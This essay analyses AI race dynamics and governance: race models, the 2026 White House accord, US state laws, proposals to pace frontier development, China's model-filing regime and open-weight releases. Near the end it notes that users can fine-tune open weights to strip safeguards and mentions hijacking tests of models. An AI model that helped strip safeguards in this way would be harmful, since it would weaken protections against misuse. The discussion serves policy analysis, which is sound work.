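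No single company has won the AI market so far. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lead has changed hands, and Anthropic and OpenAI each earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

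Some models allow for this. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed. In Gan's model, a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. But the market's history may be a poor guide if AI begins to improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then grow too large to close.

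The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits misuse badly. An AI model six months behind the leader can still help someone attack a computer network, and the followers' strongest models are often available to download. The least careful capable lab therefore matters more for misuse than the leader does. The original model fits loss of control over the most advanced AI better, because the leader's caution may matter most there.

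The teams are also unequal. When capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends only on its lead over the second team. A dozen Chinese labs that are all eight months behind would therefore put no more pressure on the leader than a single one would. On this reasoning, the three American companies at the top create more of the pressure to hurry than the many Chinese developers do, though Chinese labs would add to it if they caught up.

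Other researchers treat the two countries as the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal sides, which it compares to the United States and China, but notes that the real race may include companies and smaller states. A two-player model would fit if each government controlled its own labs, but at present neither government controls how fast its labs develop AI.

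### Commitments and laws in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on what its models can do, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee.

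The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards in place and aim to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

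The accord shows how a small field makes agreement easier, since six signatures covered all the American leaders. But it is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan doubts that the accord will slow anyone down, because each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster. If audits led all three labs in the model to raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also move faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. If the labs devoted the same 25% to safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4%. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

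State laws are binding, but they also let companies set their own pace. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for such reports. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

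A revenue threshold suits an industry with a few rich leaders. It spares small companies the paperwork, but it misses a newcomer that publishes a powerful model before earning much revenue. The penalties are small for the companies the laws cover. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its annualised revenue of $65 billion.

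Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the new rules.

### Proposals to pace development

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei's November essay proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

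Anthropic also acted alone when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on capabilities.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks, so most of that time would not be lost. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

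The waiting periods look more useful. If labs kept to 14-day waiting periods throughout takeoff, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. All of these delays are medians of wide ranges.

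Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, and safety research would probably need much longer.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race this close. That is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when the technology arrives. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of compute they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

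OpenAI proposed an agreement between labs on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Without a way to measure capability, even a small number of labs could not keep to a limit on it.

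Competition law is another obstacle. Gan notes that regular meetings between rivals to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to slow research would go further than the accord does.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether an American slowdown would be enough. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports coordinating with China on safety but wants to keep export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious.

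### How China's filing system works

China's main safeguard is compulsory. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. Filing takes several steps:

1. The developer assesses its own model, training data and safeguards against an official standard.
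2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, together with its test questions and lists of blocked keywords.
3. Officials review the documents and question the model themselves.
4. The regulator's national office makes the final decision.

A technical document from February 2024, on which a national standard now builds, lists the 31 risks that the tests cover. They fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

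None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can design a biological weapon, break into a network or escape human control, so a developer could pass without testing for these dangers. Some of the preparation may still help, because a company that has built filters for political content can use similar filters for other requests.

Independent tests suggest that filing has not made Chinese models safe against severe misuse. DeepSeek and Z.ai have to file because they offer public chatbots in China, yet Concordia AI and CAISI found serious gaps in their models' built-in safeguards. The public chatbots may be safer if the companies add their own filters.

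The system also acts late and leaves gaps. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing, and a new version in a registered model family can have very different abilities from the one officials tested. It is also unclear whether posting weights online counts as a service. The export controls Beijing proposed in October would cover some open models, but mainly for trade and security reasons.

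China's regulator has recently warned about biological risks and loss of control, a sign that China's priorities may be changing. The regulator already has the legal power to delay a launch, so it could add tests for these dangers more easily than American officials could build a similar system from nothing.

### Whether a strong regulator can make up for numbers

In principle, a common rule can work even with many labs. The condition for Gan's common rule does not include the number of labs, because the rule stops every lab from speeding up, so none has reason to fear that its rivals will. Ten labs under such a rule would develop AI at the same pace as three.

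The regulator has to notice when a lab breaks the rule, and that gets harder as the number of labs grows. China's regulators cannot closely study the thousands of services in their registry, but they do not need to if only a dozen or so developers can train a frontier model. A rule based on training compute could concentrate inspections on those developers and leave the other services to lighter checks. But the rule would have to change as algorithms improve, because labs would need less compute to build an equally dangerous model.

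Having few developers makes enforcement faster, as when a single American order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. Chinese officials can put similar pressure on a company, but they cannot switch off a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

Even a government with perfect control over its labs could tell them to hurry, because it may also want its own country to win. China's local governments pay companies for filing models, and the national government wants Chinese AI to spread. The American accord came from an administration that promotes rapid development. A race between countries would leave less time for work on alignment, make cooperation on safety harder and encourage secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

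The two governments have taken small steps to manage this. Amodei mentions an American plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

### Open weights and safety

Open weights let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. For example, customers could learn things from CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had not published. Outsiders can test closed models too, but the developer decides how much access they get and can change the model or end their access at any time.

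Researchers can also use open models to look for better safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from a training dataset, then trained models on it from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models that had only been trained to refuse requests. But they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a request, and at 6.9 billion parameters they were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

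Gan makes a less familiar argument for openness. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added to the shared frontier. In Gan's model, labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Chinese labs come closer to this than American ones, but they publish finished models after a delay and keep much of their research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

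This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capabilities usually raises the risk, because the two models involve different kinds of information. A lab that sees a rival's scores learns how close the race is, which can make it hurry. A lab that also receives the rival's methods can catch up without neglecting safety, and it knows that any lead of its own would disappear just as quickly. Publishing benchmark results without methods may therefore be the worst combination for safety, though neither model is a direct test of this.

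The main argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. Within weeks of GLM-5.3 Flash's release, so many other companies were offering it that Z.ai could not have withdrawn it even if it had found a dangerous flaw. Releasing an improved version would not solve the problem, because people who want the old one could keep using it.

Users can also train safeguards away. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could already do. By this standard, a release is acceptable if even the worst version people could make from it would add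 little danger.

That test gets harder to pass as models improve, but a developer can pass it by pointing to a more dangerous model that someone else has already released. With many developers, the least cautious one can therefore weaken the standard for all the others. Keeping models closed also provides only temporary protection. Restricting Mythos gave defenders only about six months to prepare, judging by Anthropic's own comparison of it with GLM-5.3.
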